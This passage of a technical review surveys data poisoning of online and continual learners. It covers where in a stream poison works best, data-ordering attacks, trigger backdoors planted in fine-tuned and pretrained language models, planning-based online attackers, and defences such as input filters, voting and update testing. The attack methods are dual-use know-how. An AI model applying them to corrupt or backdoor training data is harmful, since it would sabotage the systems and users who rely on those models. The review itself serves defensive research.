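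Based on the first term alone, the first point has about 45% of the last one's influence at a constant rate of 0.005, because each of the 399 later updates keeps 99.8% of the earlier change. Under fast decay from 0.1, the schedule used for all the datasets except email, the rate at step t is 0.1/(0.4t) = 0.25/t. The first step is 400 times as large as the last, and later updates keep 57% of it, so the same term gives the first point 228 times the last one's influence.

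Slow decay does not fit this simple account. Its first step is 20 times as large as its last and 22% of it remains at the end, so the first point should still have 4.4 times the influence of the last. Yet the attacks targeted the end of the stream, so the curvature must account for the difference. It needs to add only about 0.4 to the shrinkage in the direction that matters to the attacker, which it would if, for example, p(1 − p) averaged 0.1 and the squared length of the examples along that direction averaged 4.

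| Learning rate at step t | First point's influence ÷ last point's, regulariser alone | The same with curvature of 0.4 | Where attacks on the final model fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.20 | End |
| Slow decay: 0.1/√t | 4.4 | 0.97 | End |
| Fast decay: 0.25/t | 228 | 130 | Start |

Real curvature varies from step to step. It is greatest for examples the model is uncertain about, where p(1 − p) reaches 1/4, and close to zero for those it classifies confidently. Under fast decay, the regulariser and curvature would have to total 4 for the last point to influence the final model as much as the first. At that value, all points would have equal influence, as in a running mean over the full history.

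The whole-stream objective favours early points, as it did in the toy stream. At the constant rate, with the regulariser alone, the first point's influence summed over all 400 models is about 275 times that of the last point, which affects only one. The effect of early poison still fades, so the attacker may need to renew it. Teach-and-Reinforce most often did best with none or a quarter of its budget reserved for the start on the two image datasets under a constant rate or slow decay, and with three quarters on the synthetic and email data.

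### Reordering honest data

Position matters even when every example is honest. Take two training steps with gradients g₁ and g₂ and Hessians H₁ and H₂, all measured at the starting parameters w₁. To second order in η, the result is

w₃ ≈ w₁ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁.

Swapping the two examples changes the last term to η²H₁g₂. For example, with squared loss, η = 0.1 and w starting at 0, training on x = 1, y = 1 and then x = 2, y = −4 brings w to −0.74. The reverse order brings it to −0.62.

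*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) used this term to attack neural networks. The attacker controls part of the system that delivers the data, such as the storage or the program that draws random batches. During the first epoch (one pass through the data), the attacker only observes the batches and trains a surrogate model on them. After that, the attacker sorts the data by the surrogate's loss, for instance from low to high.

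When the attacker only changed the order of whole batches, the best accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker instead sorted individual images so that each batch held images with similar losses, accuracy never passed 31%, and the networks reached their best result in the first epoch, before the sorting began. Unrepresentative batches probably explain most of this damage. When the experimenters drew new batches for every epoch, changing only the order of the batches lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10. It also had almost no effect on a news article classifier.

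The harm can outlast the attack. When Shumailov and colleagues reordered the batches in only the tenth epoch, accuracy was still three percentage points lower at epoch 100.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by feeding the network clean images whose combined gradient resembles that of images with a trigger. With a flag-like trigger, an attacker who could see the victim model got the network to assign the chosen class to 91% of test images with the trigger, compared with more than 99% for ordinary poisoning. Without access to the model, the best rate was 68%. With a trigger made of nine white lines, the rates were only 34% with access and 18% without, where chance is about 10%.

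Reordering training data is better suited to degrading a model than to steering it toward a chosen result. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concluded that someone would be unlikely to reach a chosen set of parameters by reordering the original training data. Reordering only a small part of the data also has a limited effect. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), the attacker arranged only the first 20 to 100 of 60,000 training examples, which lowered accuracy modestly but did not stop the network from learning.

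### Neural networks and language models

Wang and Chaudhuri tested linear classifiers on very short streams, but later experiments on large networks support their finding about learning rates, at least for the end of the stream. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) planted strings in the data used to fine-tune language models and measured how strongly the models memorised them. At a constant learning rate, the median memorisation score rose from 3.7 for strings placed early to 8.7 in the middle and 13.3 near the end. When the rate decayed along a cosine curve, the scores were 8.8, 8.2 and 1.3. The same considerations apply to poison that a model has to remember, although these strings were not an attack.

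In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how the position of poisoned examples in the training data affects a backdoor. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Poison at the end of the data worked well at a constant learning rate if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, but it failed when the rate fell linearly during training. Poison at the start mostly failed under both schedules because the clean data that followed removed the backdoor. Poison spread throughout the dataset worked best.

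The advantage of poisoning the start of the stream under fast decay therefore did not appear in this test. The difference in learning-rate schedules may explain why. A rate proportional to 1/t has lost 95% of its initial value by the twentieth example, so later data can do little to repair the model. A linear schedule still has half its initial rate at the midpoint, so later clean data can still undo early poison.

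The model's state when the poison arrives also matters. With only 20 poisoned examples and a constant learning rate, Souly and colleagues could plant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. They suspect that the clean training had made the behaviour harder to learn. They saw no such effect in pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training. They inserted ten batches of poison at three different points in the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, using the same learning rate each time, and four batches were enough to plant a backdoor at every point.

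In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) applied the same product of updates to pretraining a 410-million-parameter language model. After dividing out the learning rate, they found that ordinary examples had very high influence briefly at the start, low influence for a long stretch, and rising influence towards the end. Gradients are large at the start and then shrink quickly, so later training removes less of the first examples' effect. An example also loses more influence when later examples resemble it. This is the same directional shrinkage that curvature causes in logistic regression. Poison about a rare subject should therefore outlast poison about a common one, though the measurements did not involve an attacker.

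In continual learning, an attacker can make a model forget an earlier task by inserting poisoned examples from that task into the data for later ones. *PACOL* (2023) reports that even a small number of these examples could have this effect, and that flipped labels did significantly more damage in continual learning than in offline training.

All these comparisons move poison from one place to another and measure the result. An attacker can also use some positions to prepare the model for others, as Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*. A training step on a batch B changes the loss on clean validation data by about

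−η ∇L_val · ∇L_B.

Normally the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, so the step helps. The attacker slightly alters earlier batches so that training on them keeps accuracy steady but makes the inner product of the two gradients strongly negative for one later batch.

Pang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 that had already trained on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs. A single poisoned batch, with no earlier tampering, lowered its accuracy from 83.4% to 72.1%. When they instead altered the batches for 1,000 updates, just under 5% of all the data the network had processed, accuracy was still 82.1% afterward, but one more update on a clean batch cut it to 27.7%. A search for the most harmful single position would have missed this attack, because the update that broke the model used clean data. The attacker had to know the model's parameters at every update and the contents of the final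 batch before it arrived.

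## Can an attacker who cannot see future data still steer the learner?

An attacker who poisons live data must decide what to do with each example as it arrives, without knowing what will come next. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) found that this made the attacker very little less effective in their experiments, because an attacker who has watched a steady stream for a while can plan for the kind of data it usually contains.

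### Poisoning as a control problem

Zhang and colleagues treated the learner as a system that the attacker tries to steer. At each time t, an honest example zₜ arrives from a fixed distribution. The attacker sees it and passes on an example aₜ, which may differ from zₜ. The learner then computes wₜ₊₁ = f(wₜ, aₜ), where f might be one step of gradient descent. The attacker knows f, the starting parameters and every example so far, but not the distribution.

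In the language of control theory, the state is the pair (wₜ, zₜ), which is all the attacker needs to know about the present. The action is aₜ. The running cost is what the attacker pays at each step:

gₜ = weight × (distance of the model from the goal model) + (size of the change from zₜ to aₜ).

The weight reflects how much the attacker cares about reaching the goal compared with keeping the changes small. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts 37% as much as the same cost now. The attacker wants a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that minimises the expected value of g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …

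Computing that expected value requires the distribution, which the attacker has to estimate. Zhang and colleagues' first algorithm does so in a loop:

1. Add the latest honest example to a record of past data, and use the record as the estimated distribution.
2. Draw an imaginary future of h examples from the record.
3. Starting from the victim's current parameters, find the h alterations that would cost least in that future.
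4. Apply only the first alteration, wait for the next real example, and repeat.

The attacker makes a new plan at each step, which engineers call model predictive control. Each plan starts from the victim's real state, so the attacker never commits to a long plan based on a bad guess. In practice, simulating one possible sequence of future data per step was enough.

The second algorithm uses reinforcement learning, which finds a policy by trial and error. A neural network trains on a simulated stream to choose an alteration for any state. Zhang and colleagues trained it once, before the attack, and then left it unchanged. This method does not need a formula for the victim's update rule.

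### A bound on the cost of ignorance

Let ε be the difference between the estimated and true probabilities, added up over all possible examples. It is 0 if the two distributions match and 2 if they do not overlap at all. If the running cost always lies between 0 and g_max, an attacker who plans with the estimate pays at most

γ g_max ε / (1 − γ)²

more than one who plans with the true distribution. The extra cost is therefore at most proportional to the error in the estimate.

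The square of 1/(1 − γ) comes from two sums. A running cost of at most g_max per step adds up to at most g_max (1 + γ + γ² + …) = g_max/(1 − γ) after discounting. An attacker who misjudges which example is likely to come next can therefore misjudge the remaining total by an amount proportional to ε g_max/(1 − γ). The attacker repeats this error at every step, and summing the discounted errors gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, each factor is 100.

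Suppose the stream contains only N distinct examples and the attacker has recorded n draws from it. Zhang and colleagues showed that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε ≤ 2 √( ln(2ᴺ⁺¹/δ) / 2n ).

The bound on the extra cost thus shrinks as 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as much data.

This guarantee is weak. The total cost cannot exceed g_max/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.01 for γ = 0.99. By the formula, ensuring this with 95% confidence takes about 100,000 observations even with only two distinct examples, and almost 14 million with 1,000. The bound also compares the attacker with one who knows the distribution, whereas a clairvoyant attacker knows the actual future examples. The evidence that an attacker loses little by not knowing future data therefore comes from the experiments.

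### Realistic attackers against clairvoyant ones

The simplest experiment used a clustering program, which sorts numbers into two groups by keeping a centre for each group and moving the centres towards incoming points. The honest points came from two overlapping bell curves centred on −1 and 1. The victim's centres started at −2 and 2 and would normally have moved inwards, but the attacker wanted them at −3 and 3. Over 500 steps, the attackers paid these total discounted costs:

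| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy, minimising only the current step's cost | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Replanning, 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The replanning attacker came within 1% of the clairvoyant one. The greedy attacker failed because altering a point benefits the attacker mostly in later steps. The learning rate was 0.01 and the weight on the goal was 10. When a centre is at distance 1 from its goal, moving the incoming point outwards by δ moves the centre by 0.01δ and lowers the goal penalty at that step by about 10 × 2 × 0.01δ = 0.2δ. The change adds a penalty of δ², so the greedy attacker stops at δ = 0.1. But the centre keeps most of that shift for many steps. If each centre receives about half the points, the discounted benefit over all later steps is roughly 67 times the immediate one. The far-sighted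 attackers therefore made large changes early, then small ones to hold the centres in place.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten tasks with real data, five using logistic regression and five using clustering. They gave the replanning and reinforcement-learning attackers 1,000 unpoisoned examples in advance. The clairvoyant attacker did best on every task, though replanning matched it on the seven tasks where replanning could look 80 steps ahead. On the other three, a limit on computing time cut the horizon to 20 steps, and reinforcement learning did better than replanning. The greedy attack was barely better than no attack on all ten tasks.

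Replanning had a time limit of 24 hours for 300 examples, or almost five minutes each, so this form of it suits only slow streams. Reinforcement learning also took 24 hours, but the training was done before the attack began.

Foresight probably added so little because the learning rate was low. At a rate of 0.01, the parameters reflect roughly the last 100 examples, so the order of the data hardly matters, and past data is a good guide to the average. The attackers could also alter every example, subject to a penalty. Zhang and colleagues did not test the case of Wang and Chaudhuri's clairvoyant attacker, who could change only K examples and had to choose their positions. The best positions in that case depended largely on the learning-rate schedule, which an attacker might know without seeing any future data. But an attacker who wants to change examples at the end of the stream must know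 when it will end.

### How far a sustained attack moves the learner

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied attackers who change only labels, and for simple learners they could calculate where the attack ends. In their set-up, one model supplies the clean label y for each input, and the goal model would give the label y*. The attacker replaces y with a mixture of the two,

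(1 − a) y + a y*,

so a = 0 leaves the label alone and a = 1 replaces it entirely. Let E be the mean squared difference between y and y*. At each step the attacker pays ½CEa² for altering labels, where C sets the price, plus half the mean squared difference between the learner's predictions and those of the goal model.

Let d be the fraction of the way that the learner has moved from the clean model to the goal model. If a linear learner receives large batches whose labels all have the same mixture a, it settles at d = a, because the best linear fit to a mixture of two linear models is the same mixture of their parameters. The long-run cost per step is then

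½E [(1 − a)² + Ca²].

Its derivative with respect to a is zero when Ca = 1 − a, which gives

d = a = 1/(1 + C).

For example, the learner moves 20% of the way if C = 4, halfway if C = 1, and 80% of the way if C = 1/4. Margiotta and colleagues obtained the same result from the full control problem, in which the attacker may vary a over time but cares mainly about the long run.

### Why accuracy collapses at C = 1

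Now suppose that the learner is a classifier, that the sign of its output decides the class, and that the attacker wants every answer reversed. The goal parameters are then the clean parameters multiplied by −1, and the learner ends with

w = (1 − d) w_clean − d w_clean = (1 − 2d) w_clean.

While d is below 1/2, the outputs shrink but keep their signs, so the learner gives the same answers as the clean model. Every sign flips once d passes 1/2, which happens when C falls below 1, since d = 1/(1 + C). At C = 1.1 the parameters are about 0.05 times the clean ones and accuracy is perfect, but at C = 0.9 they are about −0.05 times the clean ones and every answer is wrong.

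The parameters change smoothly as C passes 1. Accuracy jumps because it depends only on the sign of each output, and because the path to this goal takes the parameters straight through zero. If the goal model's parameters pointed in another direction, the boundary between the classes would turn gradually and accuracy would fall gradually too. Operators who watch only accuracy could miss an attack like this one until it had almost succeeded. They would see signs of it earlier if they also tracked the size of the outputs, which shrinks before accuracy drops.

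### Small batches are easier to attack

With small batches, the attacker can exploit differences between examples. Margiotta and colleagues analysed a greedy attacker who weighs the cost of altering the current labels against the learner's distance from the goal after the next update. Take a single feature x that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and batches of one example. The greedy choice for small learning rates is

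a = (1 − d) x² / C,

so the attacker changes labels most when x is large, which is also when an example moves the learner furthest. The average push towards the goal is the mean of ax². Since x⁴ averages 3 for a normal distribution, this push is 3(1 − d)/C. The clean part of the labels pulls back with average strength d. The two balance at d = 1/(1 + C/3), so altering labels is effectively three times cheaper.

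In a batch of B examples with the same a for every label, the batch average of x² takes the place of x². The mean of its square is 1 + 2/B instead of 3, and the balance becomes

d = 1 / (1 + C × B/(B + 2)).

At C = 1 this gives:

| Batch size | Distance moved towards the goal, d | Average alteration, a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The attacker thus makes more progress with smaller changes when the batches are small. If the attacker can alter each label separately, d = 1/(1 + C/3) regardless of batch size.

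A linear model, a perceptron with a smooth output and a two-layer network all followed this formula closely in simulations with ten features. Accuracy declined gradually with small batches, because the learner fluctuates around its average position, and more steeply with larger ones.

Margiotta and colleagues then attacked classifiers of real images: handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, and cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. For the digits, they attacked logistic regression and a small convolutional network, with all parameters free to change. For the animals, they retrained only the last layer of two large pretrained networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. Accuracy collapsed in all four cases once the attacker's penalty for altering labels was low enough, and smaller batches again made the attack stronger. The setting was controlled, because the clean labels came from a trained network of the same design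 as the victim. The results for the small convolutional network came from single runs.

In the simulations, the clairvoyant attacker performed best on the attacker's objective, and an attacker who used one constant value of a performed worst. The greedy attacker did only slightly worse than the clairvoyant one, and on the same data stream the two steered the linear learner along almost identical paths. The clairvoyant attack was too difficult to compute for the two-layer network, so the comparison covers only the simpler models.

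This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result that a greedy attacker achieved almost nothing, because their attacker ignored all later benefits. Margiotta and colleagues accounted for those benefits by multiplying the cost after the next update by a factor that they tuned on past data. For the linear learner, this factor should in theory equal the number of steps over which the learner forgets, which was 50 in their simulations. An attack that needs little computation can therefore replace long-range planning if the attacker knows how long the learner remembers.

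### Damage that builds up unnoticed

Both groups of attackers want the model to reach a goal and stay there. Pang and colleagues' accumulative attack instead aims for a sudden failure that comes too fast for operators to stop. As each batch arrives, the attacker alters its images so that their combined training gradient points in a direction close to

∇L_clean + c ∇(∇L_val · ∇L_trigger).

The first term, the gradient of the unaltered batch, keeps the model accurate. Training against the second term lowers the inner product of the validation and trigger gradients. The constant c balances secrecy against harm. The attacker does not need to see the intermediate batches in advance, and uses the current parameters in place of the unknown future ones. Knowing the trigger batch in advance is realistic mainly for someone who can supply it.

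The attack's most dramatic result, the fall from 82.1% to 27.7% accuracy in one update, overstates what altered data can do. It came from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send in gradients, and the attacker altered the gradients directly. When Pang and colleagues altered only images on CIFAR-10, the damage was much smaller:

| Trigger batch | Change in accuracy without build-up | Change after build-up |
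|---|---|---|
| Clean | +0.7 points | −4.0 points |
| Poisoned | −2.9 points | −6.9 points |
| Poisoned and refined during the build-up | not tested | −11.0 points |

The poisoned trigger images here differed from the originals by up to a tenth of the full pixel range. A version that reached −12.0 points also raised the momentum of the victim's optimiser, which an attacker with access only to data could not do. Build-up still more than doubled the damage from a poisoned trigger batch and made a clean batch harmful.

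### A stream that keeps its character

Zhang et al. and Margiotta et al. both assumed that honest examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and neither paper tested a drifting stream. If the data drift, old records mislead the attacker. Using only recent data leaves a smaller sample, and because the bound on the error scales as 1/√n, keeping a quarter of the data doubles the bound.

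Drift can also help the attacker, because a learner that must adapt to real change may adapt to poison as well. Hu and Duan proved a version of this for continual learning with a penalty on moving away from earlier parameters. If the attacker shifts the average of the data in a fixed share of the tasks, even by a limited amount each time, then for some learning problems no choice of penalty guarantees that the model converges to the best one. A penalty strong enough to keep out the poison would also keep out genuine new information. This is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that every such attack succeeds.

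### Seeing the victim's parameters

Most of these attackers read the victim's parameters at every step. Zhang and colleagues' attacker could instead calculate them, because it knows the starting point, the update rule and every example. For some learners, an attacker doesn't even need the starting point. In the earlier toy stream, where deviations fade quickly, an attacker could run a copy of the learner on the same data from a different starting point and soon have almost the real parameters. This isn't guaranteed to work for neural networks, because two copies with different starting values can end up with different parameters.

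Some attacks do not need future data. In Margiotta and colleagues' large-batch case, the constant mixture a = 1/(1 + C) steers a linear learner to the same point as the best adaptive policy. Watching the learner helps mainly when batches are small. In continual learning, *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* describes an attacker who has data from only one task and cannot access the trained model or any earlier or later task.

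### Controlling only part of the data

Zhang and colleagues' attacker may alter every example, which few real attackers could do. Margiotta and colleagues also considered an attacker who reaches only a share ρ of each batch, and found

d = 1 / (1 + C × B/(ρB + 2)).

With C = 1 and batches of 100, d falls from about 0.50 to 0.11 when the attacker controls 10% of the labels instead of all of them. For large batches, the effective penalty for altering labels rises from C to C/ρ.

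The formula still allows a complete takeover if C is low enough, but only because a can exceed 1, which makes the altered labels more extreme than the goal model's. In large batches with the same alteration throughout, d equals ρa, so an attacker with 10% of the data would need a = 5 to reach d = 0.5, the half-way point where accuracy collapses. If the clean label is 1 and the goal label is −1, the altered label would be −9, which any filter on the range of labels would catch. With a limited to 1, an attacker needs at least half the data to reach the same point.

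An attacker can do better by choosing which labels to change. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied one who has access to a share k of each batch and may flip a share b of the labels there, so that ρ = kb. At every update, the attacker looks for flips that turn the training gradient away from its honest direction. In a linear classifier with separate weights for each class, let G_c be the part of the honest gradient that belongs to class c. Flipping the label of x from y to c changes the inner product of the honest and poisoned gradients by

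(G_y · x − G_c · x) / B.

The attacker makes the flips that lower it most. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that this is the best choice for a single step, though not necessarily for the whole run. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this attack generally did more damage than flipping the same number of labels at random, and flipping 5% of the labels could be enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable.

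For the same ρ, access to more of the data usually helped the attacker more than many flips within a small part of it. An attacker who can flip any tenth of the labels has more harmful candidates to choose from than one who must flip every label in a fixed tenth. Their attacker still saw the parameters at every round, but they suggested training a surrogate on the accessible data when the parameters are hidden.

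Accumulative poisoning also works when the attacker controls only part of each batch. When Pang and colleagues altered 10% of each batch and refined the trigger batch during the build-up, the trigger lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, compared with 12.0 when they altered every image.

These attacks show what particular methods can achieve, and a cleverer attacker might do more. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculated upper limits instead. Their attacker watches the learner's entire history and adapts to it, but each incoming example is poison only with a fixed probability ρ, and the poison must lie in the feasible set. To find a limit, they choose a function V of the parameters and look for a number M such that, for every state w and every feasible poison point,

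harm(w) + (expected V after the update) − V(w) ≤ M.

Summing this inequality over a long stream cancels all the values of V except the first and last, so no attacker strategy can raise the average harm above M.

Suppose a learner keeps a running average with update w′ = (1 − η)w + ηz, where honest data has mean 0 and poison is no larger than r. If harm is the value of w, we can use V(w) = w/η. The expected change in V is at most −w + ρr, and adding the harm w gives M = ρr. An attacker who supplies 5% of the stream can therefore shift the long-run average by at most 0.05r, whether or not they know future data.

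Bose and colleagues computed such limits for mean estimation and linear classifiers, and tested the classifiers on image tasks with 1% to 5% poison. None of the attacks they tried exceeded the limits, but the strongest fell short of them, so the worst possible damage lies somewhere in between. They left deep networks to future work. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey from the same year, still listed online and accumulative poisoning among the topics needing research.

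## Which defences work when data keep arriving?

The most direct defence for an online learner is a filter that discards suspicious examples before the model updates on them. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) measured a filter's strength by how fast an attacker can move the model to the one they want, using only poison that passes the filter. The attacker knows the filter and the whole data stream, and may insert up to K poison points anywhere in the stream.

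The victim is a logistic-regression classifier. For an example x with label +1, its update is

w ← w + ηx / (1 + exp(w · x)),

so the parameters move in the direction of x. An example x with label −1 has the same effect as −x with label +1, so one can draw every accepted example as a point with label +1. The feasible set then becomes a single region of space. Now draw an arrow from the origin, pointing in the direction from the current model to the goal model.

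In the easy regime, the region contains at least a short piece of the arrow, beginning at its start. The attacker can choose poison points on that piece to move the model straight towards the goal, and can make them smaller as the model gets close.

In the hard regime, a convex region (one without dents or holes) contains every accepted point, and the arrow, drawn here from the learner's initial parameters, never enters it. Each update adds a positive multiple of an accepted point to the parameters. These multiples cannot add up to a move along the arrow, so no amount of poison produces the goal model.

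In the intermediate regime, anything from a rapid attack to none may be possible. Wang and colleagues illustrated this with a single parameter that starts at 0.5, a goal of 1 and a learning rate of 1:

| Inputs the filter accepts, with label +1 | Poison points needed to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| Anything up to 10 (easy regime) | 1 |
| Only x = 2.5 | Impossible: the first point overshoots to about 1.06 |
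| Only x = 10 | At least 8 |
| Only x = 20 | At least 551 |

Large inputs work slowly here because the model already classifies them confidently, so their gradients are tiny. The "impossible" case is less reassuring than it sounds because an attacker would usually be satisfied with 1.06.

### Limiting the size of inputs

A simple filter accepts any input whose norm is at most R. The accepted region is a ball around the origin that contains the start of every arrow, so this filter is always in the easy regime.

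Each poison point can remove at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance between the model's parameters and the attacker's goal. To bring the model within ε of goal parameters of length λ, the attacker needs at most about C ln(λ/ε) points, where C depends on R and the learning rate. If each point halves the distance, ten points leave less than 0.1% of the original distance, and twenty leave less than a millionth.

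A tighter limit raises C only in proportion to 1/(ηR). Suppose the model starts at zero, the goal has length 1, and both η and R are 0.1. Each point then removes about 0.5% of the remaining distance to the goal, so fewer than 1,500 points bring the model within 0.1% of it. Halving R roughly doubles that number, but the filter also discards more honest data.

### Independent labels

Operators can also restrict attackers to clean-label poisoning by having someone other than the attacker label the inputs. This stops an attacker who wants to reverse the labeller's rule but allows changes that agree with the rule.

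For example, suppose the labeller gives +1 to every input whose first feature is positive, and the model has learned this rule with parameters (1, 0). An attacker cannot move the parameters to (−1, 0), because that would take examples whose labels contradict the labeller's rule. But the attacker can move them to (1.1, 1) by submitting small multiples of (0.1, 1), which the labeller correctly marks +1. These examples point from the current parameters towards the target, so the attack is in the easy regime. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the resulting model gets about 23% of them wrong, although every label was correct. Wang and colleagues analysed independent labelling but did not test it, because they had no suitable labelling functions for their datasets.

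### Distance from the class centre, and the Slab filter

Two other filters compare each example with the centre of its class, which the operator calculates from an initial dataset. The first rejects an example if its distance from the centre is above a threshold. The second, called Slab, limits only the displacement along the line between the two class centres. Its score for an example (x, y) is

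|(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)|,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the centres and μ_y is the one for the example's own class. The learner accepts points between two parallel planes on either side of that centre. Both filters also keep an overall limit on length.

Suppose the centres are (3, 4) and (−3, 4), and the attacker wants to reverse the weight on the first feature. The distance filter is in the hard regime up to a threshold of 3, because every accepted point then pushes the first parameter in the honest direction. Above 5, the accepted circles contain the origin and the attack becomes easy. With the Slab filter, the attack is also hard up to a displacement of 3, but becomes easy immediately above it.

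Slab keeps more clean data than a distance threshold does at the same level of protection. If the data had 100 features, each varying around the class centre with a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean example would be about 10 from its centre. A distance threshold of 3 would reject nearly all clean examples, while a Slab limit of 3 would keep 99.7% of them because Slab measures distance in only one direction.

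Those other directions are also the defence's weak point. The guarantee covers attackers who push against the line between the centres, as in a reversal, but an attacker who wants to tilt the model sideways can still submit examples with large sideways features, limited only by the overall cap on length.

### How the filters performed

Wang and colleagues tested the filters on breast-cancer records with 9 features, film reviews with 100, and two image tasks with 784. The attackers added 80 to 200 poison points at the end of the stream, aiming to produce the honest model with every parameter reversed. The Slab filter stayed in the hard regime even when it kept 70% to 80% of the honest data, and no attack succeeded there. One of these attacks maximised the model's loss instead of aiming for the reversed model, so the result does not depend entirely on that goal.

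When the filter was strict, some attacks also failed in the easy regime because the attackers ran out of poison points. With the learning rate raised to 1, these attacks succeeded in the easy regime but still failed in the hard one. A filter that withstands a fixed number of poison points may therefore only slow the attacker down.

In a second experiment, the attacker controlled a random 10% of positions, did not know the future data and tried to cause errors throughout the stream. Slab again did best on every dataset. The length limit did worst, although the distance filter did not beat it on the film reviews. Slab also kept errors low when the attacker controlled 20% of the stream.

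Errors were lowest on the breast-cancer data and highest on the film reviews. Wang and colleagues explained this by comparing how fast the model learns with how fast an attacker can poison it. In their easiest example, the input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. The model can learn the whole rule from any one honest example, and an attacker who adds one poison point for every ten honest ones can make it misclassify at most 10% of honest examples.

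In the paper's hardest case, the model has 10,000 parameters and each honest example concerns only one of them. An honest example raises that parameter by about 0.5, so ten raise the total across all parameters by about 5. A single poison point of the same length can lower 1,000 parameters by about 0.016 each, which lowers the total by about 16. With the same share of poison, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples.

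### Trusted data and honest change

Both centre-based filters assume that the attacker could not alter the initial dataset. In the example above, flipping 10% of the labels in each class would move each centre a tenth of the way towards the other and lower the Slab limit for the hard regime from 3 to 2.4. Points chosen to rotate the line between the centres could do more damage.

Filters also discard some honest data. Errors were usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of honest examples. Stricter filters slowed learning, and looser ones let poison work faster. In the two theoretical examples, a length limit below 1 would reject every honest example and give the attacker full control of the model.

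If legitimate data drift, a filter with fixed centres will reject more and more of them. Recalculating the centres from recent data solves this but lets an attacker shift them with poisoned data, as happened to the running-mean detector that Kloft and Laskov studied.

Many systems detect drift with a separate detector that compares recent examples or errors with earlier ones. At a first warning, the system starts to store new examples and trains a replacement model on them, which takes over if the difference grows. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) points out that existing detectors cannot distinguish real drift from malicious drift. An attacker can trigger a false alarm in a stable period so that the system adapts to poison. During real drift, the attacker can supply contradictory examples to slow or stop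 adaptation. Noise filters may catch isolated bad examples but will miss a cluster of poison that looks like a coherent new pattern. The paper proposes a detector that learns the structure of recent data and is less sensitive to corrupted examples, on the assumption that poison makes up only a small part of the stream.

No detector can separate the two in every case. Hu and Duan proved their limit for continual learning with a one-parameter example. Task t supplies a value yₜ, which is the true parameter w* plus noise, and the learner computes

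wₜ = cₜwₜ₋₁ + (1 − cₜ)yₜ,

where cₜ is between 0 and 1 and rises with the penalty on change. If an attacker adds s to every yₜ, the expected error after T tasks is

s + (c₁c₂…c_T)(w₀ − w* − s).

If the product of the c's shrinks to zero, the error tends to s. Otherwise, the learner never fully corrects its initial error, even without an attacker. The poisoned data look exactly like honest data with a true value of w* + s, so only outside information could reveal the attack.

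### Averaging and voting

Another approach is to dilute the poison that gets through. The simplest version averages the model's parameters over every step of the stream. This protects against late poison but preserves the effects of early poison. In the toy stream of ten examples, a poison point at the end left the final model at 0.4 instead of 2, while the average of the ten models is 1.84. When the poison point comes first, the final model recovers to 1.98, but the average is only 1.60.

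Voting limits the damage more strictly. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained a separate model on each period of data and let the latest k models vote. They assumed that an attacker can post any amount of poison but cannot backdate it. If the attack began within the last six months and each model uses one month of data, the poison can affect at most six models. If k is 24 and the 18 older models vote 13 to 5 for the correct answer, that answer still wins 13 to 11 even when all six newer models vote for the wrong one.

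This gives a guarantee against unlimited poison over a limited time, whereas certificates for fixed datasets usually hold only up to a certain number of poison points. The guarantee weakens if each model trains on several months of data, because one month of poison then reaches several models. With 12 months of data per model, a month-long attack can affect 12 models.

Wang and Feizi tested voting among models that sorted news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories, with monthly updates. With 24 models, each trained on one month of headlines, a sizable share of predictions was provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy was only slightly below the 54.1% of a single model trained on the latest month.

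The effect of using older data varied with the subject. When Wang and Feizi trained a single model on the last 12 months of data instead of the last month, accuracy on world news fell from 59.0% to 25.6%, but accuracy on travel rose from 52.3% to 62.3%. Voting is therefore a better defence for subjects that change slowly.

### Testing an update before keeping it

Operators can also test each new model on held-out data and restore the previous one if accuracy falls. This works only if the held-out data are clean and cover what the attacker wants to damage. Continual learners often can't meet the second condition because they no longer have data from earlier tasks. In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) exploited this gap by poisoning a new task's data, which lowered accuracy on an earlier task of the attacker's choice.

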